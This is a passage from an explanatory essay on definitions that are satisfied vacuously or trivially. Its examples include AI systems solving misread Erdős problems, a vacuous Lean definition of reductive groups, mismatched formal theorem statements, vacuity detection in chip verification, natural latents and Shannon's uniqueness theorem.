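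Mutual information also doesn't depend on what the information is for. Learning whether a number from 1 to 10 is even provides one bit, and so does learning whether it is greater than 5. If the number is the length of ladder someone needs to bring, only the second is much use for estimating it. "Information" covers several concepts, and Shannon's formula is robust for the one that assumes unlimited computing power and treats all bits alike.

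### Concepts that may have no robust definition

Some readers doubted that human values have a True Name at all. A person's preferences can contradict one another, change under manipulation and depend on beliefs in things that don't exist, such as ghosts. Telling an AI system to do whatever the person will approve of in hindsight doesn't help, because the system could brainwash the person into approving.

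Wentworth replied that things often look messy only because nobody has found the right way to describe them. As an undergraduate, he argued to his adviser that biology was inherently too messy for some of their research goals, but later decided he had been completely wrong. He also thinks a complicated value can have a simple "pointer". What makes a nail valuable is complicated, but competition and sellers' reputations reliably lead to good nails, and economists can state the conditions under which they do. A critic had argued that such mechanisms work only within limits, and that a clever enough factory owner or an irrational enough economy would break them. Wentworth thinks knowing those limits in advance is part of what makes the formulation robust.

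It is unclear what evidence would settle the disagreement. Wentworth says that repeated failure by many able people with strong incentives would count against a True Name existing, but he thinks few people have the skill to find one, so there have been few such tests. Another reader worried that the optimistic view could never be refuted, because its supporters could always blame a failure on having started from the wrong concepts.

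Collective values are a harder case for the optimists because Kenneth Arrow and others have already ruled out the obvious definitions. They proved that no method of combining individual preferences meets certain short lists of reasonable conditions. One reader still expected to find useful and robust definitions in this area, but only by giving up the original idea of what a group wants. The reader suggested that whoever finds such a definition will probably decide the old name was misleading and choose a new one. Tarski made a similar offer when he proposed the word "frue".

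## What happened when AI systems worked to the letter of a problem

In December 2025 an AI system worked through 700 unsolved mathematics problems and produced 63 correct answers, but 50 of them answered a different question from the one intended. The system was looking for proofs and counterexamples, not definitions. Most other systems that mathematicians have tried on long lists of problems weren't looking for definitions either, so these results are evidence about degenerate definitions only by analogy.

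The analogy is close when a problem asks whether an object with certain properties exists. The properties then act as desiderata, and an object can have all of them for an uninteresting reason, as the discrete metric does. But most words in a mathematical problem already have exact meanings, and if the wording is unclear, someone can look up the source paper. A list of desiderata for "agent" or "optimisation" has neither advantage, so misreadings might well be more common there. However, people who write such a list usually know that the concept is hard to define, and may check the result more carefully.

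### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many open problems in his papers. In 2023 Thomas Bloom started a website that collects them, and by early 2026 it listed 1,179, of which 483 had solutions. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site then marked as open. Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose and had a component that checked them. After a week it returned 212 answers as potentially correct.

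Mathematicians then graded the answers. They found 12 ambiguous, for example because the question itself was open-ended. The other 200 came out like this:

| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Almost four out of five correct answers therefore missed the point, often because the system had read the problem in a way that made it trivial. These 50 answers come from only 7% of the 700 problems, so they don't show that four out of five Erdős problems are badly worded. They make up most of the correct answers because the system could solve the easy misreadings, while nearly all the intended problems were too hard for it. For example, if 50 problems had an easy misreading and the system solved all of those misreadings but only 2% of the other 650 problems, it would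 also produce 50 answers that miss the point and 13 that don't. A program that searches for definitions would produce a similar imbalance if the intended definition were hard to find and a trivial one were easy.

A few of the faulty questions contained mistakes by Erdős or by the website, but Feng and colleagues found that the cause was usually a term or symbol with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but nobody had given Aletheia that explanation. One of their examples is *convolution*, a way of combining two sequences. It has two standard forms, and a reader who sees only the symbol has to guess which is meant. In additive convolution, the sixth term of the result depends on pairs of numbers that add up to 6, and in Dirichlet convolution on pairs that multiply to 6. If every term of both sequences is 1, the sixth term is 5 under additive convolution and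 4 under Dirichlet convolution.

Their other example is completeness. In one common usage, a set of whole numbers is complete if every large enough whole number is a sum of different members of the set, and strongly complete if removing any finite number of members leaves it complete. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) are complete but not strongly complete, because removing the 1 leaves only even sums. A correct proof about one property may therefore not establish anything about the other.

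Giving the system the site's conventions would probably have prevented many of these misreadings, though Feng and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 happened because the system lacked them. A stronger prover wouldn't necessarily help, since the 50 proofs were already correct. Formal verification wouldn't necessarily help either, since it checks the proof against whatever statement someone has written down.

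It took longer to establish whether each answer addressed the intended problem and whether somebody had already published it than to check the proofs. Of the 13 answers that survived, five pointed to solutions in the literature and three rediscovered known ones. The remaining five seemed to be new, but three of them solved only part of a problem, and Feng and colleagues thought none deserved a research paper of its own.

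### A missing condition in problem 75

Problem 75 is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. The *chromatic number* of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that joined points always have different colours. An infinite graph may need infinitely many colours, and ℵ₁ is the next size of infinity after that of the whole numbers. An *independent set* is a set of points with no lines between them.

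The website asked whether there is a graph of chromatic number ℵ₁ that is easy to colour in every finite part. More exactly, for every ε > 0, any n of its points should include an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) points, as long as n is large enough. Aletheia correctly answered yes:

1. Chris Lambie-Hanson proved in 2020 that some graph of chromatic number ℵ₁ has the following property. Any part of it that needs k colours, where k is at least 3, has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) points.
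2. So n points need at most about log₂(log₂ n) + 3 colours. For 65,536 points, that is 7.
3. Points of the same colour form an independent set. With 7 colours, the most common one covers at least a seventh of the points, which here is 9,363.
4. As n grows, n divided by log₂(log₂ n) + 3 eventually exceeds n^(1−ε), however small ε is.

A different internal model solved a stronger version, in which the independent set must include at least a fixed fraction of the n points. The graph it used has one point for each pair (x, y) with x before y in an enormous ordered set, and a line between (x, y) and (y, z). Any n of these points include an independent set of at least n/4, which can be shown by tossing a coin for each element of the ordered set and keeping the pairs whose first element came up heads and whose second came up tails. No line joins two of the kept pairs, because the element they share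 would have to be both heads and tails. Each pair is kept with probability 1/4, so at least one outcome of the tosses keeps at least n/4 of them. Feng and colleagues had to repair another part of the proof by assuming the continuum hypothesis, which states that ℵ₁ is also the number of real numbers.

They then learned from outside experts that Erdős had meant to ask for a graph that also has exactly ℵ₁ points. A graph never needs more colours than it has points, so the intended graph needs the largest number of colours possible for its size. The graph in the stronger proof has 2^ℵ₁ points, which is too many. The website had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős that left out the condition on the number of points. He included it in another 1995 paper and in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi.

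Telling Aletheia the website's conventions would not have helped here. The answer wasn't suspiciously easy either, since it relies on a substantial recent theorem. But the 1982 paper already proves the stronger version, without the condition, by essentially the same argument. Mathematicians rarely pose a problem they have just solved, so anyone who read that paper had reason to suspect that the open question was a different one.

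### Problems 124 and 728

Problem 124 concerns sets of different whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question was whether, for any such set, every large enough whole number is a sum of different powers of the numbers in the set. The website's wording allowed the power d⁰ = 1 for each d, so the available numbers for 3, 4 and 7 are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on.

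The rest follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. If a list in increasing order starts with 1, and no number on it is larger than 1 plus the sum of all the earlier ones, then every positive whole number is a sum of different entries. Let x be the next number on the list. The powers of each d that come before x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), so all the numbers before x add up to at least x − 1, and the criterion holds.

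Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved this version in late 2025. The harder version, which Erdős and his co-authors had published elsewhere, requires the powers to start at d¹ or higher. This excludes 1, so Brown's criterion fails at the first number. The harder version also requires that the chosen numbers have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor. Feng and colleagues say the flaw was easier to see here than in problem 75 because the solution followed so directly from the literature.

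Problem 728 asks for infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n for which a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where 5!, for example, means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Both a and b must be at least some fixed fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by more than a given multiple of log n. Taken literally, the problem is trivial. If a = n, both products equal n!·b!, so the first divides the second, and b can be half of n.

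Contributors to the website worked out that a and b should also each be smaller than n by at least a fixed fraction of n. A small example of the intended kind is a = 5, b = 7 and n = 10, where 10!·2! is exactly 12 times 5!·7!. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved this reconstructed problem in January 2026. Kevin Barreto, who ran the systems and is one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work, apparently by Carl Pomerance. The argument still answered the intended question, because people had corrected the wording before the systems started.

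### A definition of "reductive" that fits every group

AI systems have also written definitions, many of them in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. In February 2026, users of a Lean discussion forum tried to get an AI system to define a *reductive group*, a concept number theorists need but which was missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library. Asher (2026), in *AI Lean definitions*, posted a first version by Anthropic's Claude. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and prominent Lean user, rejected it because it gave the wrong result in number systems where adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. Kim Morrison, another forum member, then gave Claude a set of lecture notes and a long post of advice by Buzzard, and asked for a new draft.

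A matrix g is *unipotent* if some power of g − 1 is zero, where 1 is the identity matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) is unipotent, because subtracting the identity leaves the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), whose square is zero. Roughly, a group is reductive if its only connected normal subgroup made up of unipotent elements is the one containing just the identity. The matrices with rows (1, t) and (0, 1), for all numbers t, form a group of unipotent elements, so that group is not reductive.

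Claude's draft applied the test to elements of an algebra of functions that describes the group, rather than to matrices. Another part of the draft required zero to be the only element of that algebra with a power equal to zero. So g − 1 passed the test only when g was 1, no group had any other unipotent elements under the draft's definition, and every group counted as reductive. This is another case of vacuous satisfaction, caused by combining two conditions that each look sensible alone.

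Morrison saw that the draft was wrong but deliberately didn't say how, and only told Claude to get a second opinion. Claude asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which reported that the definition made every group reductive. Codex also listed four other problems, including that multiplication in the draft's groups didn't depend on order, although matrix multiplication usually does.

Claude then revised the draft. The next morning, Buzzard found that the entry for "reductive group" added no condition to the one for a general algebraic group. The entry for the narrower concept "semisimple group" added only the condition "True". Every group therefore still qualified, though for a simpler reason than before. Morrison had asked only for a preliminary sketch and had allowed it to be incomplete, so these lines may have been placeholders. Lean still accepts them because it allows definitions that apply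 to everything.

### How often the formal statement is the wrong one

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended theorem. A post on Buzzard's Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), illustrates this with a wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a whole number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

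Someone would soon notice this mistake, because no proof of a false statement can pass the checker. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If someone mistyped the condition on n so that no number met it, the statement would be vacuously true and could be proved in a line or two. Requiring a proof therefore filters out most formal statements that are too strong but leaves those that are too weak, much as misreadings piled up among Aletheia's correct answers.

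It is hard to estimate how often formal statements are vacuous or subtly wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models, and Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture that Christer Lech made in 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, and in some cases it seems to have released unfinished work. The 13% includes only missing statements. The share of vacuous or subtly wrong ones could be higher or lower, because nobody had systematically checked the other statements when the post appeared.

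OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, had a different kind of mismatch. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code accurately reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the formal statement may be fine even though the code and the paper differ.

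How much people need to check depends on the theorem. In August 2026, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The agents produced 13 million lines of code in eleven days. People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, and the agents wrote all the intermediate statements and checked one another's. An odd intermediate definition would not invalidate the result, because the final statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, and Lean checks every step leading to it.

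Other theorems require many new definitions just to state. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. According to Xena, the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. If the library had defined one of the listed groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. The proof is weaker evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove, such as a definition of "simple" that excludes too many groups.

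### Statements that people wrote beforehand

One safeguard is to settle the statement of a problem before anyone has a proof. The Riemann zeta function equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever that sum converges, and it has a standard extension elsewhere. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe adding this statement to Mathlib. They also formalised a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on prime numbers, so mathematicians had already used these definitions to prove a classical result from the same area.

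On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read, as the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed the statement.

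They had checked four things:

- Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is correct.
- The code compiles.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several independent proof checkers accept the proof.

For the third check, volunteers wrote a file that contains only the statement and uses only Mathlib, and two separate programs compared it with the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compared all 8,322 files in the proof's copy of Mathlib with the official versions, byte for byte, which ruled out the possibility that somebody had altered the definition of the zeta function there.

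Only the first check required human judgement about what the hypothesis means, and experts in Lean and number theory had already made that judgement. Machines could do the other checks because they had an agreed statement to compare against. Researchers who want to define "agent" or "deception" have no such statement.

A problem's official wording can also rule out an unwanted solution in advance, although people may then argue about whether the exclusion applies. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. Proving this is part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists checked that the Lean code matched the problem and said they were satisfied.

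Woit (2026) disagrees in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, arguing that the official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes OpenAI's proof. The description rules out proofs of what it calls weak existence, which show that a series of approximations has some limit but leave open whether the limit has the expected properties. It allows such a proof only if other methods establish those properties. Witten called OpenAI's proof a "very important milestone", but that doesn't settle whether it meets the official wording. Running the proof through more proof checkers would not answer Woit's objection, because he is not objecting to a mistake in it.

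Chow (2025) argues in *Mathlib as a source of definitions* that no formal procedure can settle whether a formal statement expresses an informal idea, because one side of the comparison isn't formal. Chow adds that this seldom matters in practice, since mathematicians rarely disagree about whether a formalisation is right. Consistency is an exception. Sergei Artemov has argued that the standard formalisation of consistency is not what David Hilbert had in mind, and that under a different one, ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem seems to rule this out, but it uses the standard formalisation, which logicians had worked with for decades before Artemov objected.

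## Checks that do not consult what people meant

Some procedures can show that a definition probably doesn't express an informal idea, even if no formal procedure can confirm that it does. They need only the definition, the requirements and the things the definition applies to.

### Replacing part of a requirement

Chip designers use programs called model checkers to find out whether a design meets a requirement in every situation it can reach. A common requirement is that every request, such as a processor's request to use shared memory, is eventually granted. A design in which no request can arrive, perhaps because somebody forgot to connect a wire, meets this requirement.

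*Vacuity detection* finds such cases by changing the requirement and checking again:

1. The model checker confirms that whenever there is a request, a grant eventually follows.
2. A program replaces "a grant eventually follows" with something impossible, such as "0 = 1". Only a design without requests can meet the new requirement.
3. The model checker runs again. If the design still passes, the original pass had nothing to do with grants.

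In general, a pass is vacuous if some part of the requirement could be replaced by any other condition without changing the verdict. Here "0 = 1" is the hardest condition to meet, so a design that passes with it would pass with anything else in the same place, and the program doesn't have to try other replacements. According to *LASA* (2025), which uses a language model to help write security requirements for chips, testing every part takes roughly as many ordinary checks as the requirement has parts. It can be much harder when the same condition occurs several times, because a replacement that makes one occurrence harder to meet may make another easier.

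Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM gave the first formal treatment of vacuous passes in 1997 and a fuller one in 2001. In their experience, about 20% of requirements typically passed vacuously when engineers first checked a new hardware design, and these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the requirement or the assumptions about the design's environment. The figure is a rule of thumb from one company, but it suggests that even experts who write formal requirements often get vacuous passes. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity checks are now standard in commercial model checkers, but nothing similar exists for most of the tests that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. For example, a test that every file in a results folder has the right format also passes if the agent produced no files.

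The check can report a problem when nothing is wrong. Some chips give each processor a turn with the memory in rotation, whether or not it has requested one. Replacing "there is a request" with "0 = 0" then makes no difference, so the check reports a vacuous pass, even though the designer may have intended this behavior. Ben-David and Kupferman, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, want to rank vacuity results by importance because users find some of them meaningless. The check can also miss a serious fault. A chip passes even if it takes a million years to grant each request, because "eventually" sets no deadline.

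The same method works on definitions. The discrete metric still meets the requirement about walking if we replace "walk" with "swim". Claude's draft definition of a reductive group needs a little more care, because some groups have no unipotent elements except the identity and are reductive, so a condition can rightly never apply in them. The draft was faulty because its condition never applied in any group, and a program could discover that without knowing what "reductive" was supposed to mean.

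"Vacuous" was itself an informal idea that needed an exact definition. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) objects that the first attempt, Beer's definition, depends on how a requirement is written, and that irrelevant changes to the design can alter the verdict.

### A robot that makes the condition false

When a chip never receives requests, that is usually an accident, but in *program synthesis* a search can produce the same kind of result systematically. Engineers write a requirement of the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system does what we want", and a tool looks for a program that meets it. If the program can influence its environment, it can meet the requirement by making the environment violate the assumption.

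Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show this with two robots in a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls let the robots change rows only in the middle column. They move one cell at a time and can't share a cell. Our robot has to keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners. It can't do this if the other robot stays in the middle forever, so the engineers assume that the other robot keeps returning to the lower left and upper right.

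The sensible strategy is to wait until the other robot has crossed, then cross, and repeat this forever. A widely used tool called slugs found a different one. If the other robot goes up to the top row, ours drives to the lower left corner and stays there. If the other robot doesn't set off at once, ours parks in the middle. Either way, the other robot can't keep returning to its corners, so the assumption is false and the requirement holds, even though our robot never has to visit the upper left corner.

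Majumdar and colleagues also require strategies to be *non-conflicting*, meaning that after any finite sequence of moves, the other robot must still have some way of meeting the assumption. No condition on a single run can express this, because a run shows only what the other robot did, not what else it could have done. They therefore changed the search algorithm. The new algorithm finds the sensible strategy, and its running time grows with the size of the problem at the same rate as the usual method's.

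Requiring a robot to be non-conflicting is a stricter test than vacuity detection. A robot that let the other robot through only if the other set off at once, and blocked it otherwise, would pass a vacuity check, because in some runs the assumption holds and our robot has to do its job, but it would not be non-conflicting. A robot that sat in the middle for a million moves before every crossing would pass both tests, since the other robot could still eventually reach its corners.

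### Asking for a non-trivial answer

People who know that something trivial satisfies a list of requirements can exclude it explicitly. Physicists did this with quantum field theory, which describes particles as excitations of fields. Lars Gårding and Arthur Wightman wrote axioms for such theories. The axioms roughly require that the laws are the same at all places and times, in all directions and at all steady speeds, that energy is never negative, that a single state (the vacuum) has the lowest energy, and that fields in two regions are independent if no light signal can connect them.

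A *free* theory, in which particles never affect one another, meets all of these axioms. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, used Lean to check a proof that a free field in four dimensions meets a closely related list. When Jaffe and Witten wrote their description of the Millennium Prize problem, nobody knew of any other kind of theory that met the axioms in four dimensions. So the problem asks for a proof that, for every gauge group of a certain type (a group of symmetries that determines the version of the theory), a "non-trivial" quantum Yang–Mills theory exists and has a *mass gap*. Jaffe and Witten, in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, spell out further conditions:

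- The theory must satisfy axioms at least as strong as Wightman's or a related set by Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader.
- It must have quantum fields that correspond to the quantities one can build at a point from the classical field strength, as long as these don't depend on arbitrary choices in how one describes the field.
- At short distances, the correlations between these fields must match the textbook predictions, including *asymptotic freedom*, the weakening of the force as particles get closer.
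- There must be an energy Δ > 0 such that every state above the vacuum has an energy of at least Δ. This is the mass gap.
- The largest such Δ must be finite.

The last condition excludes another trivial theory, one that contains only the vacuum. That theory has no states above the vacuum, so every Δ meets the mass gap condition vacuously and there is no largest Δ.

The mass gap condition doesn't exclude free theories, since a free theory of particles with mass also has a gap. The word "non-trivial" is meant to exclude them, but Jaffe and Witten don't define it. Defining it as a departure from the bell-curve statistics of a free field wouldn't be enough. The square of a free field, after a standard correction that removes an infinite term, also departs from those statistics and still meets the axioms, although nothing in it interacts. The conditions on the fields and on short distances exclude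 this example much more firmly because they describe Yang–Mills theory in particular. Physicists could write those conditions only because they already knew a great deal about the theory they wanted.

Mint reports that OpenAI's October 2026 proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists gives no insight into the mass gap. Even for existence alone, a sufficient list of conditions was hard to write. In the committee's fourth statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The five-member committee, which included Jaffe, knew what was missing and wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

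### Two requirements that block each other's trivial answers

A list of requirements can also exclude trivial answers without naming them, if each requirement rules out the trivial answers that meet the others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) propose two such conditions in *Natural Latents*. They want to know when a concept in one mind is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another, so that people and AI systems, for example, could translate between their concepts.

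A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable Λ *natural* for two observations X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation.* Given Λ, the observations are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ)·P(X₂ | Λ). So Λ accounts for everything the observations have in common.
- *Redundancy.* Each observation alone determines Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H(Λ | X) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Λ after someone sees X.

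Suppose somebody picks a gold or a silver coin at random and flips it twice. Both coins are fair. Ann sees which coin it is and how the first flip lands, and Ben sees which coin it is and how the second flip lands. Here is how three candidates for Λ do:

| Candidate | Information the observations still share, given the candidate | Uncertainty about the candidate after one observation |
|---|---|---|
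| A constant, such as the number 7 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Which coin it is | 0 | 0 |
| A full copy of both observations | 0 | 1 bit |

The constant is redundant, because Ann and Ben both know what 7 is, but it doesn't explain why they always report the same colour. The full copy explains everything, but Ann can't work it out alone because she didn't see the second flip. Only the identity of the coin meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is the temperature of a gas in a container. Any small region of the gas reveals the temperature almost exactly, and given the temperature, the detailed states of regions far enough apart are nearly independent.

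At most one variable can also satisfy both conditions, apart from relabeling. Suppose Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy. Ann and Ben can each work out Λ′ from what they saw, so their answers always agree. But given Λ, what Ann saw is independent of what Ben saw, so their answers can always agree only if Λ′ has just one possible value. Λ therefore determines Λ′. If both variables satisfy both conditions, each determines the other.

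Wentworth and Lorell use this to guarantee translation. If Bob makes the same predictions as Alice about the two observations, and his latent variable accounts for everything the observations have in common, then it determines Alice's natural latent, however strange his model looks. They also prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, so each has to determine Alice's.

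Sometimes no such variable exists. Suppose the coins look identical, the gold one lands heads 90% of the time and the silver one 10%, and Ann and Ben each see only how one flip lands. If each flip alone determined Λ, Ann's heads would have to give the same value as both Ben's heads and Ben's tails, because either combination can happen. The same is true of Ann's tails, so Λ would be a constant. A constant doesn't satisfy mediation, because the two flips agree 82% of the time. The identity of the coin satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because one flip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it.

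Real observations are rarely exact, so Wentworth and Lorell allow small errors. If Ann and Ben each see ten flips of the mystery coin, either of them can nearly always tell which coin it is. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.003 bits, so the coin's identity is very nearly a natural latent. But a generous tolerance admits the trivial answer again. If each of them sees one flip and the tolerance is a third of a bit, a constant counts as an approximate natural latent because it misses mediation by only 0.32 bits, while the coin's identity is excluded because its error is 0.47 bits.

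Approximate agreement about predictions may also not be enough for translation. Suppose a cable carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the cable is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, tiny compared with a million, yet Alice's natural latent is the entire message while Bob's is a constant.

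A natural latent can also meet all the conditions without being the variable someone wanted. Suppose two people read the same newspaper, and it printed the wrong football score. The natural latent of their beliefs about the match is the printed score, and it is provably unique. Someone who wanted to know the actual result would get the wrong score. The conditions take the observations as given, so they can hold even when both observations come from a bad source.

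### Requirements that only one formula meets

Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty is the standard example of a successful uniqueness theorem. In 1948 Shannon asked how to assign a number H to a set of probabilities p₁, …, pₙ so that it measures how uncertain the outcome is. He required three things:

- A small change in the probabilities changes H only slightly.
- When n outcomes are equally likely, H increases with n.
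- If a choice happens in two stages, H for the whole choice is H for the first stage plus the average H for the second.

He proved that only one formula meets them, H = −K·Σ pᵢ·log pᵢ, where the positive constant K sets the unit. The main steps are short enough to follow with a die:

1. Let A(n) be the uncertainty of n equally likely outcomes. Rolling a die amounts to choosing one of two groups of three numbers, then one of the three. So A(6) = A(2) + A(3), and likewise A(mn) = A(m) + A(n) for any m and n. The only increasing functions like this are multiples of the logarithm. In bits, A(n) = log₂ n.
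2. Now suppose an outcome has three possibilities with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. We can get these by dividing the numbers on the die into groups of three, two and one.
3. Rolling the die then amounts to choosing a group and then a number within it, so log₂ 6 = H + ½·log₂ 3 + ⅓·log₂ 2 + ⅙·log₂ 1.
4. Hence H = 2.585 − 0.792 − 0.333 = 1.459 bits, which is what the formula gives.

The same argument works for any fractions, and the first requirement extends it to all other probabilities.

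A theorem like this removes underdetermination, and the rule that every uncertainty is zero fails because it doesn't increase with n. In first-order logic, Beth's theorem turns this kind of uniqueness into an explicit definition. But the theorem that led MacDermott and his co-author back to expected utility also proved uniqueness, up to a choice of unit, and for them the result was unwelcome. The two proofs have much the same form, so something else must explain why only one of the results was unwelcome.

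Shannon likewise wrote that the theorem was not needed for his theory and mainly made the definition plausible, and that the real justification would be what followed from it. One consequence concerns compression, although none of the three requirements refers to codes. If a long message consists of the letters A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, writing them as 0, 10 and 11 takes an average of 1.5 bits per letter. Shannon proved that no code from which one can always recover the message averages less than 1.459 bits per letter, and that better codes can come as close to this limit as one likes.

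### Definitions that agree

It is also reassuring when people who start from different ideas arrive at equivalent definitions. In the 1930s, several logicians tried to define exactly which functions a person or machine could calculate by following fixed rules. Alonzo Church used a notation for building functions out of other functions. Gödel, following a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used systems of equations. Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, based on what a clerk does with pencil and paper. Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing soon proved that these definitions pick out the same functions. Gödel, however, doubted that the early definitions captured the intended concept.

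This kind of agreement is good evidence that a definition doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of notation. A function that is computable in one of the usual general-purpose programming languages is computable in all of them. The length of a program does depend on the language, and that dependence defeated the attempt to measure AIXI's optimality by averaging over environments. The shared definition of computability is also nontrivial, since Turing proved that no machine can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

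Two definitions can agree and still both leave something out. The *primitive recursive* functions are built from simple arithmetic through a fixed scheme of repetition. They are exactly the functions computed by programs in which the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop starts. Someone who knew only these two definitions might wrongly conclude that they capture computability. Both exclude a function that Wilhelm Ackermann described in 1928, which grows too fast to be primitive recursive but which anyone can calculate with enough paper and patience.

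None of the definitions from the 1930s limits time or memory. A function counts as computable even if calculating it for a ten-digit number would take longer than the age of the universe. That suited logicians who wanted to know what is possible in principle. Computer scientists later developed separate definitions for what can be computed in a reasonable time.

Quantum field theory has a similar case. Osterwalder and Schrader's axioms describe a theory in ordinary four-dimensional space instead of space and time, and Jaffe and Witten describe the general theory that makes them equivalent to axioms of Wightman's kind. But in a comment under Woit's *Formalization of QFT?*, the physicist Erhard Seiler wrote that neither set fully suits gauge theories, such as Yang–Mills theory. The axioms may suit certain combinations of fields, such as the one that describes energy and momentum, but Seiler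 thinks it isn't clear that these combinations capture all the physics. If he is right, both sets have the same gap, and a proof that they are equivalent would not detect it.

The value of agreement depends on why people agree. Wentworth and Lorell used two versions of their definition of natural latents, and conjectured that whenever something approximately meets one version, something also meets the other. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* reports that a step in their first proof was invalid and that they found a new proof a year later. The result is useful, but two definitions by the same people are less independent than Church's and Turing's. Trivial definitions pose a worse problem. If ten AI systems searched separately for the shortest definition of a distance function that meets the axioms, they might well all return the discrete metric.

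Each of these checks removes a kind of degeneracy that people have learned to recognise, but a definition can pass all of them and still be the wrong one. Shannon's formula isn't vacuous or trivial, and it is the only one that meets his requirements. Ludwig Boltzmann had reached essentially the same formula in 1872 while studying gases. Suppose a website wants to measure how hard its users' passwords are to guess. Half of the users choose "123456", and each of the others picks at random from 2²⁰ passwords, about a million. By the two-stage rule, the uncertainty is 1 + ½ × 20 = 11 bits, the same as if everyone had picked at random from 2,048 passwords. But an attacker's first guess would open half of the accounts on this website, compared with about one in 2,048 if everyone had picked that way.

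## Telling a degenerate case from a surprising discovery

The owner of the password website could see that Shannon's formula was the wrong choice, because an attacker's first guess showed what it left out. Other cases are less clear, because when a definition gives an unexpected answer, either the definition is bad or people had misunderstood the concept. For example, excluding whales from "fish" improved the definition, but excluding trout would have been a mistake.

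### The picture frame

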